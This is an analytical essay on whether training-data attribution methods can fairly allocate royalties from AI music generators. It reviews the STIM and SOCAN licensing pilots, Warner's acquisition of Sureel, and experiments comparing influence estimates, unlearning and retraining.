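An undated product description by Sureel explains how its system works for images, though the music system may differ. The customer first gives Sureel the dataset used to train or fine-tune the model. Sureel then uses an AI model to convert each image into numbers that represent its content. When a user later generates an image, Sureel needs only the prompt and the finished image, which it combines with those numbers to assign a percentage to every creator in the dataset.

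None of these steps involves retraining a model without one creator's work. If the percentages come from comparing the encoding of the output with the encodings of the training images, they measure something closer to perceived similarity than to leave-one-out influence. Sureel may do more than it discloses, since companies have good reasons not to publish everything they sell. But a songwriter who reads "3%" on a statement will probably think their song caused 3% of the output, and the description doesn't justify that reading.

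Percentages also don't show when no song had much influence. Suppose removing any one of 1,000 songs would leave an output almost unchanged. A system that always distributes 100% will still give some songs larger shares than others, and tiny errors in the raw scores can determine which ones. This may be tolerable for payment, because the month's money has to go to somebody, but the percentages would be poor evidence in court that an output derives from a particular song.

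The description of the procedure doesn't include an error rate, a retraining correlation or a comparison with any other method. STIM's material on the licence doesn't cite any such test either, and STIM would have little reason to call the technology untested if it had a convincing one. Outsiders therefore have no published basis for judging whether Sureel's scores are good or bad.

The first version of the licence would be unusually well suited to testing Sureel's predictions because its repertoire is small. Somebody could train a modest model on the full repertoire, train again without one owner's catalogue, and compare the measured change with Sureel's prediction. Repeating this for 20 catalogues, with several random seeds each, would cost far less than the same test on a large commercial generator. STIM's terms, read literally, would require a new licence for each run, but STIM could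 waive the fee.

### Models trained without attribution

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Sureel's method has to be part of training, so it doesn't work for Suno's and Udio's existing music models. If attribution relies on information that the software records while the model learns from each creator's work, nobody can recover it from the finished model. The developer would have to train again with Sureel's software in place.

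This limit comes from one company's design and doesn't apply to attribution in general. Influence functions work on finished models if the developer supplies both the parameters and the training data. Sureel also seems to offer a less demanding version of its own image product, which needs only the dataset, alongside an "integrated" option. Both approaches still require the developer's cooperation.

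Suno would have trouble even if it wanted to cooperate. In a court filing that Gozzi's presentation quotes, Suno said its training data includes "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. An attribution provider would need those files, with an owner's name attached to each, and most of the owners never gave permission. The STIM licence therefore doesn't help a songwriter whose music was already used to train such a model. Gozzi wouldn't tell Desmarais whether the agreement would compensate anyone for past scraping, and said the focus was on future use.

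It is also unclear how much the licence has paid the people it does cover. The DeepLearning.AI article, which appeared soon after the launch, gave no examples of payments, and STIM's explanations of the licence don't mention any.

### Warner buys the neutral party

On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026), one of the three largest record companies, announced that it had agreed to buy Sureel. The companies didn't disclose the price, and Sureel will keep operating as a separate platform, according to *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese technology site iThome.

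The sale is awkward for STIM, whose launch statement made "neutral, third-party attribution technology" central to the licence. Sureel had also long argued for independent attribution, as 陳 notes. Sureel's new owner has a huge catalogue and stands to gain if attribution scores favour it.

An attribution system could favour Warner without anyone falsifying a score, because its design involves many defensible choices, such as how much weight to give melody compared with the sound of the production. One weighting might favour songwriters with memorable tunes, and another labels with expensive recordings. If the owner of a large catalogue also owns the company that chooses the weighting, other rights holders will want evidence that the choice was fair. Without published accuracy tests, they couldn't distinguish bias towards Warner from ordinary error.

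The immediate danger is probably small. The first version of the licence draws on a small group of rights holders, so Warner may have little or no stake in how STIM divides this money. The conflict would grow if STIM added Warner's songs to the repertoire, or if other societies copied the Swedish model and hired Sureel. Some independent companies seem willing to accept the conflict. In July 2026 Sureel announced a partnership with Symphonic Distribution, which serves independent artists and labels.

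STIM's licence requires an attribution provider that STIM has approved. Sureel is only one example, so STIM could approve a competitor without rewriting the licence. It could also have two providers score the same songs. Agreement between them wouldn't prove that either is right, since both could mistake resemblance for influence, but a large disagreement over Warner's catalogue would be worth investigating.

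### Doubts about tracing one song among millions

According to 陳, Billboard's coverage of the sale described attribution as highly contested. Supporters see it as a way to pay rights holders according to use. Some researchers doubt that anyone can determine one work's real contribution when a model is trained on tens of millions of works.

The companies are more confident in public. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI, the attribution startup* quotes Sureel as saying that Warner's backing would let it deliver on its mission "at scale". A Canadian competitor, Musical AI, promises "precise percentage breakdowns" of what influenced an output, according to Global News' *Fixing the mess of AI-generated music*. Neither statement answers the researchers' objection, because a system can calculate a percentage to several decimal places even if the number is inaccurate.

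Newer evidence from image generators supports the doubters. Dai and Gifford, two MIT researchers, took a model trained on the work of 744 artists and compared its images with the versions it would have produced if each artist in turn had been left out. According to Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), they concluded that most images from models with large training sets can't be traced to particular training data. They call this "attribution decay", because attribution gets harder as the training set grows.

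The effect may not hold for music, and an output that no single artist changes much could still depend heavily on a whole genre. But if it does hold, attribution will be easier with STIM's small repertoire than with a larger one. A successful pilot with a limited set of works would then be weak evidence that attribution would work for millions, and the licence could end up using the fallback to divide most of the money.

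### Canada tests the technology first

SOCAN, Canada's counterpart to STIM, announced a collaboration with Musical AI on 20 July 2026 (SOCAN, 2026). It will recognize the company as an approved technology partner. The collaboration is based on the principles that AI companies should use music only with its creators' consent and that creators should get credit and payment when their work influences an output. Musical AI scores songs and recordings separately. A society that represents only songwriters needs this separation to avoid claiming money for features of the recording, such as a drum sound.

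The agreement between SOCAN and Musical AI doesn't immediately create a royalty system, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). SOCAN Magazine's message to members, *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*, presents the project as a test of whether attribution is accurate and reliable enough for payment. In the initial pilot, the partners will run Musical AI's existing technology on a selection of publicly available AI-generated outputs. They will test members' data only with explicit permission.

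SOCAN is right to ask about accuracy before it pays anyone, but public outputs are a weak test of accuracy if they come from generators whose training data is secret. If Musical AI attributed 4% of a song to a particular Canadian band, SOCAN could not check whether the model had trained on that band's music. Complete Music Update (2026), a trade publication, reports considerable debate over whether attribution tools can work without access to the AI company's data or are just "smoke and mirrors".

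A more informative pilot would use a generator with a known training set and add decoys. SOCAN could give Musical AI 1,000 candidate songs without revealing which 900 the developer had trained on. The other 100, the decoys, can't have influenced the generator directly, so any credit they receive is an error. If SOCAN picked decoys that sound like the generated songs, the test would also show whether the tool detects influence or only resemblance.

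## An experiment comparing influence estimates with retraining and with musical similarity

The Swedish and Canadian schemes depend on scores that outsiders can't check. Deng and colleagues could check their scores because they used music models small enough to retrain many times. In the December 2025 version of *Computational Copyright*, they propose a royalty system called Generative Content ID, after YouTube's Content ID.

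Content ID compares the sound of each uploaded video with fingerprints of registered recordings. If a wedding video contains two minutes of a pop song, the software finds the match and YouTube can send the video's revenue to the song's owner. The software sometimes flags the wrong video, but whether a video contains a recording is a matter of fact.

A generated song usually contains no existing recording to match, so Generative Content ID estimates each training piece's leave-one-out influence on the song and multiplies it by the song's earnings. A piece with 2% of the influence on a song that earns $50 would get $1.

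### The two models

The smaller experiment used Music Transformer, a model that writes piano music one event at a time, and MAESTRO, a collection of about 200 hours of mostly classical performances from a piano competition. Deng and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 excerpts and generated 178 pieces. The larger experiment used the Anticipatory Music Transformer, which has 124 million parameters, and TheoryTab, a collection of melodies and chords that users transcribed from commercial pop songs. They trained this model on 28,000 excerpts and generated 500 pieces. This larger setup resembles the one behind Hookpad Aria, a commercial assistant for songwriters.

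Both models work with notes, not sound, so we can't learn from the experiment how to pay for a voice or a drum sound. The pop model was also first trained on other music and then fine-tuned on TheoryTab, but the scores cover only the 28,000 TheoryTab excerpts. If a platform paid by these scores, the writers of the other music would get nothing.

### How TRAK and LoGra shrink the gradients

For the pop model, the gradient of a single piece is a list of 124 million numbers. Computing the influence function requires such a list for every training piece and every output, plus a correction for curvature. TRAK and LoGra make this feasible by projecting each list to a short one.

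TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix. This roughly preserves lengths and angles, so two gradients that pointed in similar directions before the projection still do afterwards. TRAK then calculates

score = output gradient × inverse of (ΦᵀΦ) × training gradient × (1 − p)

The gradients here are the short ones. Each row of Φ is one training piece's short gradient, and the small matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. In the last factor, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the training piece. This factor reduces the score of pieces that the model already predicts confidently.

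LoGra uses the structure of the network to shorten the gradients. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but its gradient at any one position in the music is the product of two lists of 768 numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra shrinks the two lists before multiplying them. If it shrinks each to 8 numbers, the product has 64. Projecting the full gradient down to 64 numbers would take a random matrix with nearly 38 million entries, while LoGra's two small matrices have about 12,000 entries in total. LoGra then applies the ordinary influence function to the short gradients.

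Both methods involved some extra training in the piano experiment. TRAK's scores were averages over 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data, and LoGra's were averages over 10 models trained on all the data. For the pop songs, TRAK used three models and LoGra used one.

### Results against retraining

Deng and colleagues then removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and calculated the retraining correlation. TRAK scored 0.301 on the piano music and 0.366 on the pop songs. LoGra scored 0.354 and 0.410 while using fewer models. Random scores had a correlation below 0.01. The researchers conclude that such methods are a "viable, scalable proxy" for the effect of retraining.

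*ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) reports similar results from a public benchmark that uses the same piano model and dataset. TRAK scores 0.318, while three methods that compare gradients without correcting for curvature score between 0.089 and 0.149. The correction seems to account for much of TRAK's accuracy.

They also applied TRAK and LoGra to a model that generates audio, which was too large for this kind of retraining test. TRAK had done reasonably well on piano notes, but at one of the audio model's three stages, its scores for different outputs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.99, so it would have credited nearly the same tracks whatever a user generated. LoGra's scores had an average correlation of 0.05 there.

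### Does similar music have more influence?

Because courts rely on perceived similarity, Deng and colleagues tested whether it could replace influence estimates. They used three measures on the pop songs. MERT and CLAP are neural networks that convert recordings into lists of numbers that software can compare. Percent melodic identity (PMI) lines up two melodies and counts the matching notes. The retraining correlations were 0.016 for MERT, 0.014 for CLAP and 0.068 for PMI.

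Musical similarity may be less of a failure than those numbers suggest, because the test adds up the scores of all the pieces in a large subset. Suppose a measure correctly picks out the five pieces that matter most to an output, but rates the other 27,995 by features that made no difference to the model. In the sum, those irrelevant ratings would outweigh the five good ones.

When the researchers ranked the training pieces by average LoGra score, the few at the top were clearly more similar to the generated music than the rest. Further down, similarity and influence were only weakly related. At the bottom, similarity rose again, most visibly when measured with MERT, so some pieces that sounded like the output apparently made it less likely. One plausible reason is that a training piece may begin like the output and then continue differently, which would teach the model to prefer the other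 continuation. The writer of such a piece might recognize their song in the output and be surprised to receive no payment.

Software's measurements of musical similarity may not match how people hear music, so the researchers also ran a listening study. They paired each of 20 generated pieces with training pieces from six positions in LoGra's ranking, from the most influential to the least, and from the same six positions in MERT's similarity ranking. Fifteen college students rated how alike the two pieces in a pair sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each student also had to recognize a pair of identical pieces, and all did.

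The ratings largely agreed with MERT and showed the same rise at both ends of LoGra's ranking. The study produced 450 usable ratings for up to 240 pairs, or about two per pair. That is enough to support a broad pattern, but not to learn much about any one pair or about what a jury would hear.

The researchers also looked for "hidden influencers", training pieces with high influence scores that sound unlike the generated piece. They put the LoGra and MERT scores on a common scale, subtracted the MERT score from the LoGra score, removed the pieces with the largest differences and retrained the model. This increased the generated piece's perplexity significantly more than removing random pieces did. Perplexity rises as a model gives the piece's notes lower probabilities.

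This is good evidence that a work can influence an output without resembling it, and a royalty system based on similarity would miss such works. But the published result covers only one generated piece, averaged over five runs. It also doesn't include the opposite comparison, removing pieces that sound like the output but have low influence scores.

### What 0.4 means for one songwriter

LoGra clearly predicts the effects of retraining better than musical similarity does. This doesn't establish that a correlation of 0.4 is good enough for royalties, because the correlation describes random groups of pieces, while a royalty goes to a particular person.

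If influences added up, the correlation for random groups would equal the correlation for individual pieces, so 0.4 is a reasonable starting guess for both. Suppose also that estimated and true influences follow a joint normal distribution, and that a songwriter's piece is truly in the most influential tenth. The method would then place it in the top tenth about 27% of the time and in the bottom half about 23% of the time, compared with 10% and 50% for random guessing.

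Results for other songwriters might be much better or worse. A few very influential pieces can dominate the sums, so a method could reach 0.4 by scoring those pieces accurately and the rest no better than chance.

The combined influence of several groups of training data may also differ from the sum of their individual influences. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the groups come in pairs, and a model succeeds only if its data includes at least one group from each pair. With two pairs, all four groups deserve the same score by symmetry, so adding the scores gives the same prediction for any two groups. But a model trained on two groups from the same pair fails, while one trained on a group from each pair succeeds. No set of individual scores can capture this difference when added, however accurate the attribution method is.

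A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a platform pays by the scores, after rescaling them so that they vary as much as the true shares do. If the true shares have variance s² and their correlation with the scores is r, the average squared error of the payments is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2(1 − r)s²

An equal split has an average squared error of s², so paying by the scores is more accurate only if r is above 0.5. When r is 0.4, paying by the scores has an error of 1.2s², which is 20% higher than an equal split. If the platform instead divides 40% of the money by the scores and 60% equally, the error falls to 0.84s².

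But the true correlation could be above 0.5, because seed noise lowers the measured correlation. The pop model has the same basic design as GPT-2, one of the models for which Vary and colleagues measured this noise. If the two are equally noisy and Deng and colleagues retrained once per subset, LoGra's 0.41 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.48, just below the threshold. If the pop model is as noisy as the image classifier that Vary and colleagues studied, the true correlation is about 0.86, and paying by the scores would remove nearly three quarters of the equal split's error. Measuring the pop model's seed noise would show which estimate is closer.

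Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, tested four audio models and found that part of every method's scores was the same for all outputs. This common part accounted for 2 to 4% of the variation in scores for standard TRAK, 6 to 13% for LoGra and up to 65% for a simpler method, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. A platform that paid by such scores would pay some pieces more than others whatever its users generated, and this error would not average out over a month of songs.

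The common part may reflect real influence. For TRAK and one simpler method, Han and colleagues retrained the models without the 10% of training segments that had the highest common scores. On average, this made the outputs less likely than removing random segments did. The removed segments had apparently helped the models in general. The parties to a royalty contract would have to decide whether to pay for that kind of help or only for influence on a particular song.

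Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* that influence estimates are not yet reliable enough for royalties, because only retraining can verify them and it is rarely feasible at scale. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, which has a rival system that records the music a user feeds into the generator, so they have an interest in this conclusion. However, the cost of retraining is a real obstacle.

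### The payment rule matters too

A platform needs a rule for turning scores into money, even if the scores are perfect. Deng and colleagues simulated several rules by dividing royalties from the 500 generated pop pieces among the 28,000 training pieces. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 when one recipient out of many gets everything. It is the average difference between the incomes of two randomly chosen recipients, divided by twice the average income. If a tenth of the recipients share the money equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.9.

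| Training pieces paid per generated piece | Gini, equal shares | Gini, shares weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.864 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.704 |
| 500 | 0.262 | 0.563 |

Under rank weighting, the second-ranked piece gets half as much as the first, the third-ranked piece gets a third as much as the first, and so on. With 500 winners per generated piece, the top 1% of training pieces get 10.8% of the money under this rule and 2.6% with equal shares. A third rule pays in proportion to the scores and gives a Gini coefficient of 0.311 with 500 winners.

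Deng and colleagues describe the rule as a "tunable knob" that lets a platform choose between a concentrated economy and a more equal one. The numbers support this, but we can learn little from them about the attribution scores. When only the top piece gets paid, 500 generated pieces can reward at most 500 of the 28,000 training pieces, so at least 98.2% get nothing and the Gini coefficient can't be below 0.982. If we instead picked 500 training pieces at random for each generated piece and paid them equally, the coefficient would be about 0.19, not far below the simulated 0.262.

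Most of the inequality under equal shares therefore comes from the number of generated pieces and the number of winners. A service that generated millions of songs would probably spread the money more widely under all of these rules. The simulation also treats each training piece as a separate recipient. A label that owned 5,000 pieces would collect the payments for all of them, so inequality could be much greater between owners than between pieces.

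The payment rule also determines which errors cost songwriters money. If only the top piece earns a payment, confusing first place with second sends the whole payment to the wrong person. If the top 500 share equally, the same mistake changes nothing, and a mistake around 500th place moves only 0.2% of the payment. But equal shares give the most influential piece no more than the 500th. Paying in proportion to the scores avoids this but requires well-calibrated scores, and Zhang and colleagues found that a good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration.

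### Attribution by unlearning

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025), Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI tried another approach on a model closer to commercial music generators. They trained a text-to-music diffusion model on a private collection of 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until music remains.

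Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. The obvious way to use it here would be to make the model unlearn each training track in turn and see how this affects a generated song, but that would take 115,000 rounds of unlearning. Choi and colleagues instead unlearn the generated song once and check which training tracks the model now handles worse:

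score of a track = loss on the track after unlearning − loss before

The method assumes that influence works in both directions, so that unlearning the generated song most worsens the model's performance on the training tracks that helped produce it. To preserve the rest of what the model has learned, the method changes a parameter less if performance on the training data depends heavily on it.

Unlearning is more similar to the influence function than it sounds. When the adjustment is small, the change in a track's loss is approximately the track's gradient, times an inverse curvature, times the song's gradient. The influence function uses the same three terms, but unlearning estimates curvature more crudely, treating each parameter separately. Agreement between unlearning and an influence function would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

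One round of unlearning takes about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics chip. Measuring the loss on all 115,000 tracks then takes five hours on eight of these chips, so each generated song requires roughly 40 chip-hours. A busy platform could not do this for every song, so it would have to score a sample, much as performing rights organizations sample radio.

Choi and colleagues checked the method by unlearning 40 of the training tracks. If the method works, each unlearned track should rank first among the 115,000. With the best settings, the average rank was 1.0, and the overall quality of the generated music stayed the same. With other settings, the average rank was 6,616, because short tracks had silence added at the end and the model was unlearning the silence.

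But this check tests the easiest possible case. It corresponds to a generator that reproduces a training track exactly, which the original Content ID could catch. A method can pass the check and still fail to identify which tracks influenced a new song.

Choi and colleagues generated 16 new two-minute songs and compared the unlearning scores with those of other methods. The correlation was 0.56 with a measure of similarity inside the generator and 0.46 with CLAP. These correlations don't necessarily contradict the near-zero results for similarity in the pop experiment, because Deng and colleagues compared CLAP with the results of retraining, while Choi and colleagues compared it with another set of estimates. They had also chosen their settings partly because the tracks most affected by unlearning were similar according to CLAP, so some of the agreement was built in.

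They did not retrain the model without the tracks the method had identified, so the study doesn't establish that those tracks influenced the songs. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) ran such a retraining test on images in a later Sony AI study, *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They took 20 generated images at a time, removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest for each, and retrained from scratch. They then generated the images again from the same random starting points. If the method had found the right training images, the new versions should differ from the originals more than versions generated after removing training images at random.

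The unlearning method that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music did barely better than chance when Serrà and colleagues tested it on three image collections. It scored between 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no better than random removal and 1 is perfect. The lists of training images it produced for two different outputs had 26 to 40% of their entries in common, compared with 2% for random lists. This overlap probably lowered its score somewhat, because removing overlapping lists takes fewer images out of the training data. The best method based on influence functions scored 0.72 to 0.79, and a new unlearning method that Serrà and colleagues designed scored 0.76 to 0.90.

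The older method might still work better on music, since Choi and colleagues tuned it separately for their model. Checking this wouldn't take hundreds of retrainings, because each retraining can test many outputs. Serrà and colleagues remove the top-ranked items for 20 outputs before each retraining, and they repeated the procedure only six times. Sony AI has already trained the music model once, so it could probably run a similar check.

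## A study of how precise attribution must be before royalties beat fixed fees

A platform that distrusts its attribution scores can pay creators a fixed fee instead of royalties. Zhang and colleagues try to work out how precise the scores must be before royalties are the better choice. They conclude that, for now, nearly every creator they studied should get mostly a fixed fee, even though four of the six researchers also worked on the royalty proposal by Deng and colleagues.

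### A fixed fee plus a royalty on a noisy score

In their model, an AI music platform offers each catalogue owner a contract with a fixed fee f and a royalty rate ρ:

payment = f + ρ × score × revenue

Suppose the platform earns $100,000 in a month and its software credits a catalogue with 2% of that. If the contract has a fee of $500 and a royalty rate of 25%, the owner gets $500 plus a quarter of $2,000, or $1,000 in total. If an error raises the score to 3% the next month, the owner gets $1,250.

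The owner dislikes such swings, even when they average out. Zhang and colleagues assume that a contract is worth this much to the owner:

expected payment − (α/2) × variance of the payment

The number α is the owner's risk aversion. A songwriter who needs the money for rent would have a high α, and a large label would have a low one. Owners sign only if the contract is worth at least as much to them as staying out.

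How much the royalty should depend on the score depends on what Zhang and colleagues call its informativeness:

informativeness = Cov(score, true contribution) / Var(score)

Informativeness is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured score. If the slope is 0.5 and a catalogue's score rises by one percentage point, the best guess is that its true contribution rose by half a point. In the simplest case, where the score's errors average zero and are unrelated to the true contribution, informativeness equals SNR/(1 + SNR). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the errors.

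### The benchmark royalty rate

Zhang and colleagues then look for the royalty rate that maximizes

ρ × Cov(attributed revenue, true revenue contribution) − (α/2) × ρ² × Var(attributed revenue)

Attributed revenue is the score times revenue, $2,000 in the example. The first term rewards a match between pay and contribution, and the second subtracts the cost of risk. The maximum is at the point where a slightly higher rate would add as much risk cost as matching. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = Cov/(α × Var), and since revenue cancels out of that fraction, the result is short:

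ρ = informativeness / α, limited to between 0 and 1

For an owner with a risk aversion of 2, an SNR of 0.05 means an informativeness of 0.048 and a royalty rate of 2.4%, while an SNR of 1 means an informativeness of 0.5 and a rate of 25%. On $2,000 of attributed revenue, the royalties would be $48 and $500, and the fixed fee would make up the rest of what the owner needs to sign. Even a perfect score would give a rate of only 50%, because the true contribution also varies from month to month and the owner dislikes that risk too.

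Under this formula, any positive informativeness justifies some royalty, so there is no threshold at which royalties start to beat fixed fees. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use one, an SNR of 1, where the score contains as much signal as noise. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

### Measuring whole catalogues

To see how precise real methods are, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a public model that generates audio from text, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. Each artist's catalogue had 10 to 50 tracks, and together the catalogues covered ten genres, including classical, hip-hop and heavy metal. They trained one model on all 22 catalogues and 22 more models that each left one catalogue out. They defined a catalogue's true contribution to a generated clip as the increase in loss on that clip when the catalogue was left out of training.

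The researchers generated 200 clips and scored them with two attribution methods. EKFAC is an influence function that approximates the Hessian in blocks, and D-TRAK adapts TRAK to diffusion models. With both methods, they added up the scores of an artist's tracks to score the catalogue.

Both methods ranked artists poorly. For a given clip, the average rank correlation between the artists' scores and their true contributions was 0.050 for EKFAC and 0.054 for D-TRAK. The ordinary correlation, which takes account of magnitude, was higher, at 0.19 and 0.18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scores contain information about magnitude that a ranking discards. The higher correlation may instead reflect catalogue size, because larger catalogues have more track scores to add up and their true effects varied more in the experiment. Comparing the scores with a count of each artist's tracks would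 show how much the attribution methods add.

The median creator had an SNR of about 0.05. None of the 22 creators had an SNR above 1 under EKFAC, and only one did under D-TRAK. That creator appears to be a classical artist with 31 tracks, and EKFAC's scores for the same artist pointed in the wrong direction. At a risk aversion of 2, no creator qualified for a mainly royalty-based contract.

Even these SNRs overstate how well the methods perform, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them after rescaling each creator's scores to fit the retraining results. For 6 of the 22 creators under EKFAC and 3 under D-TRAK, the scores tended to fall when the true contribution rose, and the rescaling reversed them. After rescaling, the SNR equals r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the scores and the retraining results. Reaching the threshold of 1 therefore requires a correlation of about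 0.71 in either direction. A platform that had never retrained its model without a creator's catalogue wouldn't know that the creator's scores needed to be reversed.

The second experiment used written notes. The researchers fine-tuned the Anticipatory Music Transformer on songs by 100 artists from TheoryTab, generated 500 outputs and tested LoGra and TRAK, the two methods from Deng and colleagues' experiment. LoGra clearly did better than TRAK, but no artist reached the SNR threshold under either method. The artists' SNRs were typically about a tenth of the threshold.

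### Scores a thousandfold apart

EKFAC and D-TRAK are the two methods mentioned earlier whose scores differ about a thousandfold in size. At the median, for each increase of 0.01 in a catalogue's true contribution, its EKFAC score changed by about 80 and its D-TRAK score by about 0.05, a ratio of roughly 1,500. For the two methods in the symbolic experiment, the ratio was about 10 trillion.

Zhang and colleagues describe EKFAC and D-TRAK as ranking creators similarly, which is easy to misread as saying that the two rankings agree. Two rankings can each have a correlation of 0.05 with the truth and be almost unrelated to each other. The methods did partly agree on which creators' contributions they could detect at all, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

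Dividing a fixed pool cancels a scale factor common to all catalogues, but it doesn't correct factors that differ between catalogues or scores with the wrong sign. The correction that Zhang and colleagues use requires retraining the model without the catalogue being scored, and a platform that could do this for every catalogue wouldn't need the scores.

Methods can also disagree because they estimate different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses small image models to compare several definitions of influence, including the effect of re-optimizing the finished model, which the standard influence function estimates, and the effect of changing a single training step. These two definitions produced almost unrelated rankings of training examples, with rank correlations of 0.04 and 0.06. A contract that bases payment on "influence" without defining it could therefore lead to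 very different payments, even if the software made no mistakes.

### How much better the scores would have to be

Zhang and colleagues estimate that current methods close about 10% of the "welfare gap" between no attribution and perfect attribution. They say that closing 50% would require the SNR to improve 25 to 40 times, which would raise the median creator's SNR from about 0.05 to about 1. That increase is actually 20-fold, so these figures are rough.

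A bigger problem with the percentages is that the paper doesn't make clear which formula produces them. The main text refers to Appendix G.4 for the formula, but that appendix is about competition between platforms and doesn't define the gap closed. Three formulas elsewhere in the paper could define it, and they give very different answers.

| Share of the gap closed | At an SNR of 0.05 | At an SNR of 1 | SNR needed to close half |
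|---|---|---|---|
| informativeness | 4.8% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 − (1 − informativeness)² | 9.3% | 75% | 0.41 |
| informativeness² | 0.2% | 25% | 2.4 |

The first row, which follows from the paper's analysis of competing platforms, is the one that fits the 50% target. The second comes from the loss formula in the main text, and the third from the approximate surplus in Appendix G.4. From an SNR of 0.05, closing half the gap would take a 20-fold improvement under the first formula, 8-fold under the second and 48-fold under the third.

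The first formula is the one to trust because it follows from the benchmark itself. Substituting the best royalty rate into the expression it maximizes gives a result proportional to informativeness. The loss formula in the main text compares two royalty rates applied to the same noisy score, but it should compare a noisy score with a perfect one. The third formula doesn't account for a noisy score varying more than a perfect one.

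So the target of an SNR near 1 still holds after the check, but the 10% figure for today's methods is doubtful. For a creator with the median SNR, the first formula gives about 5% and the second about 9%. The published figure combines creators with very different SNRs, so we can't tell from the median which formula produced it. If the second formula did, the 10% and 50% figures are on different scales.

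### Why a platform would pay royalties at all

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a platform interested only in profit would pay no royalty based on the scores, however precise they were. Suppose an owner would accept a certain $1,000 a month, and the platform instead offers a royalty that averages $1,000 with a standard deviation of $100. If the owner's risk aversion is 0.002 per dollar, the risk costs the owner half of 0.002 times the variance of 10,000, or $10. The platform would therefore have to pay $10 more on average for the same catalogue. More precise attribution reduces this extra payment, but a fixed fee remains cheaper.

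The benchmark rate therefore depends on a second goal, that pay should follow contribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a platform, an auditor or a regulator might share the goal. Many songwriters surely do. But the experiments alone can't establish when royalties are "better", because someone first has to decide how much a closer match between pay and contribution is worth.

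The formula makes that decision implicitly, by counting one unit of covariance as worth exactly one unit of risk cost, so the result depends on the currency unit. An owner whose risk aversion is 2 in dollars has a risk aversion of 0.02 in cents, because the payment becomes 100 times larger and its variance 10,000 times larger. With an informativeness of 0.048, the royalty rate is 2.4% in dollars. In cents the formula gives 238%, which the limit cuts to 100%, even though the owner's preferences and the quality of the scores are the same.

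An explicit weight on matching, in the same currency, would fix this. The rate would still rise in proportion to informativeness, so an owner with an SNR of 1 would get about ten times the royalty rate of an owner with an SNR of 0.05, unless the limit applied. But 2.4% and 25% are illustrations, not recommendations for a contract.

A profit-seeking platform might also pay royalties to encourage creators to make better music. In an extension of the model where creators' effort matters, the best royalty rate for encouraging effort is about 98% for three example creators, while the benchmark formula gives them at most 38%. This incentive can't apply to songs that already exist, because royalties can't improve them. But if a platform commissions new training music, the incentive could overturn the conclusion that fixed fees are better.

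The choice between a fixed fee and a royalty on the score also leaves out a third option, which is to pay an owner an agreed share of revenue, such as 2%, whatever the attribution software reports. Zhang and colleagues object that flat licensing fees don't grow with the platform's revenue. This payment would, and it would contain no attribution error. STIM's fallback rule in Sweden works roughly like this, as do the many blanket licences that charge a percentage of revenue, although the collecting society then has to divide the money.

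### How far to trust the measurements

The experiments probably make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because the retraining results are noisy too. Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalogue. If the noise from training is λ times as large as the real effect, even a perfect attribution method could reach an SNR of only 1/λ. Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.43 for an image classifier, which would limit the SNR to 0.29, below the royalty threshold. Their ratios for language models would limit it to between 2.6 and 5.3. Nobody has measured the ratio for these music models.

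Averaging over several retrainings, as in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), would reduce the problem. *LoRIF* also paired its test runs, so that the model trained on all the data and the models trained with an example missing had the same starting parameters and data order. Five such rounds for the 22 catalogues would take 115 training runs instead of 23.

As a check on their data, Zhang and colleagues note that leaving out a catalogue raised the loss in 97.6% of 4,400 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model trained on all 22 catalogues generated the clips, and a model tends to predict its own output better than another model does. Retraining on all 22 catalogues with a new seed would probably raise the loss too. The size of that increase would show how much of the measured contribution is unrelated to the missing catalogue.

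Adding up track scores may also be a bad way to score a catalogue. Koh and colleagues show that the strong correlations they found for groups in simple models need not hold in general. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead made an image model unlearn a whole group of training images at once and measured how much worse the model then fit a generated image. On a collection with ten classes of images, this method identified the class that retraining showed to be most influential 73% of the time. Summed D-TRAK scores identified it 61% of the time, plain image similarity 66%, and summed TRAK scores 12%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

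The rank correlation across all ten classes was only 0.27, even for the unlearning method. A method can therefore be fairly good at finding the largest contributor despite a low rank correlation. But the task was much easier than the music experiment, because a picture of a truck depends more on the truck class than a rock song depends on one of several rock bands. With 16 artistic styles, the unlearning method's success rate dropped to 46%.

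### One clip or one month

A more basic problem is that a score in the model covers everything the platform generated in a billing period, while informativeness in the experiments describes how well the scores track differences between single clips. An owner is paid on the total, where random errors on single clips mostly cancel.

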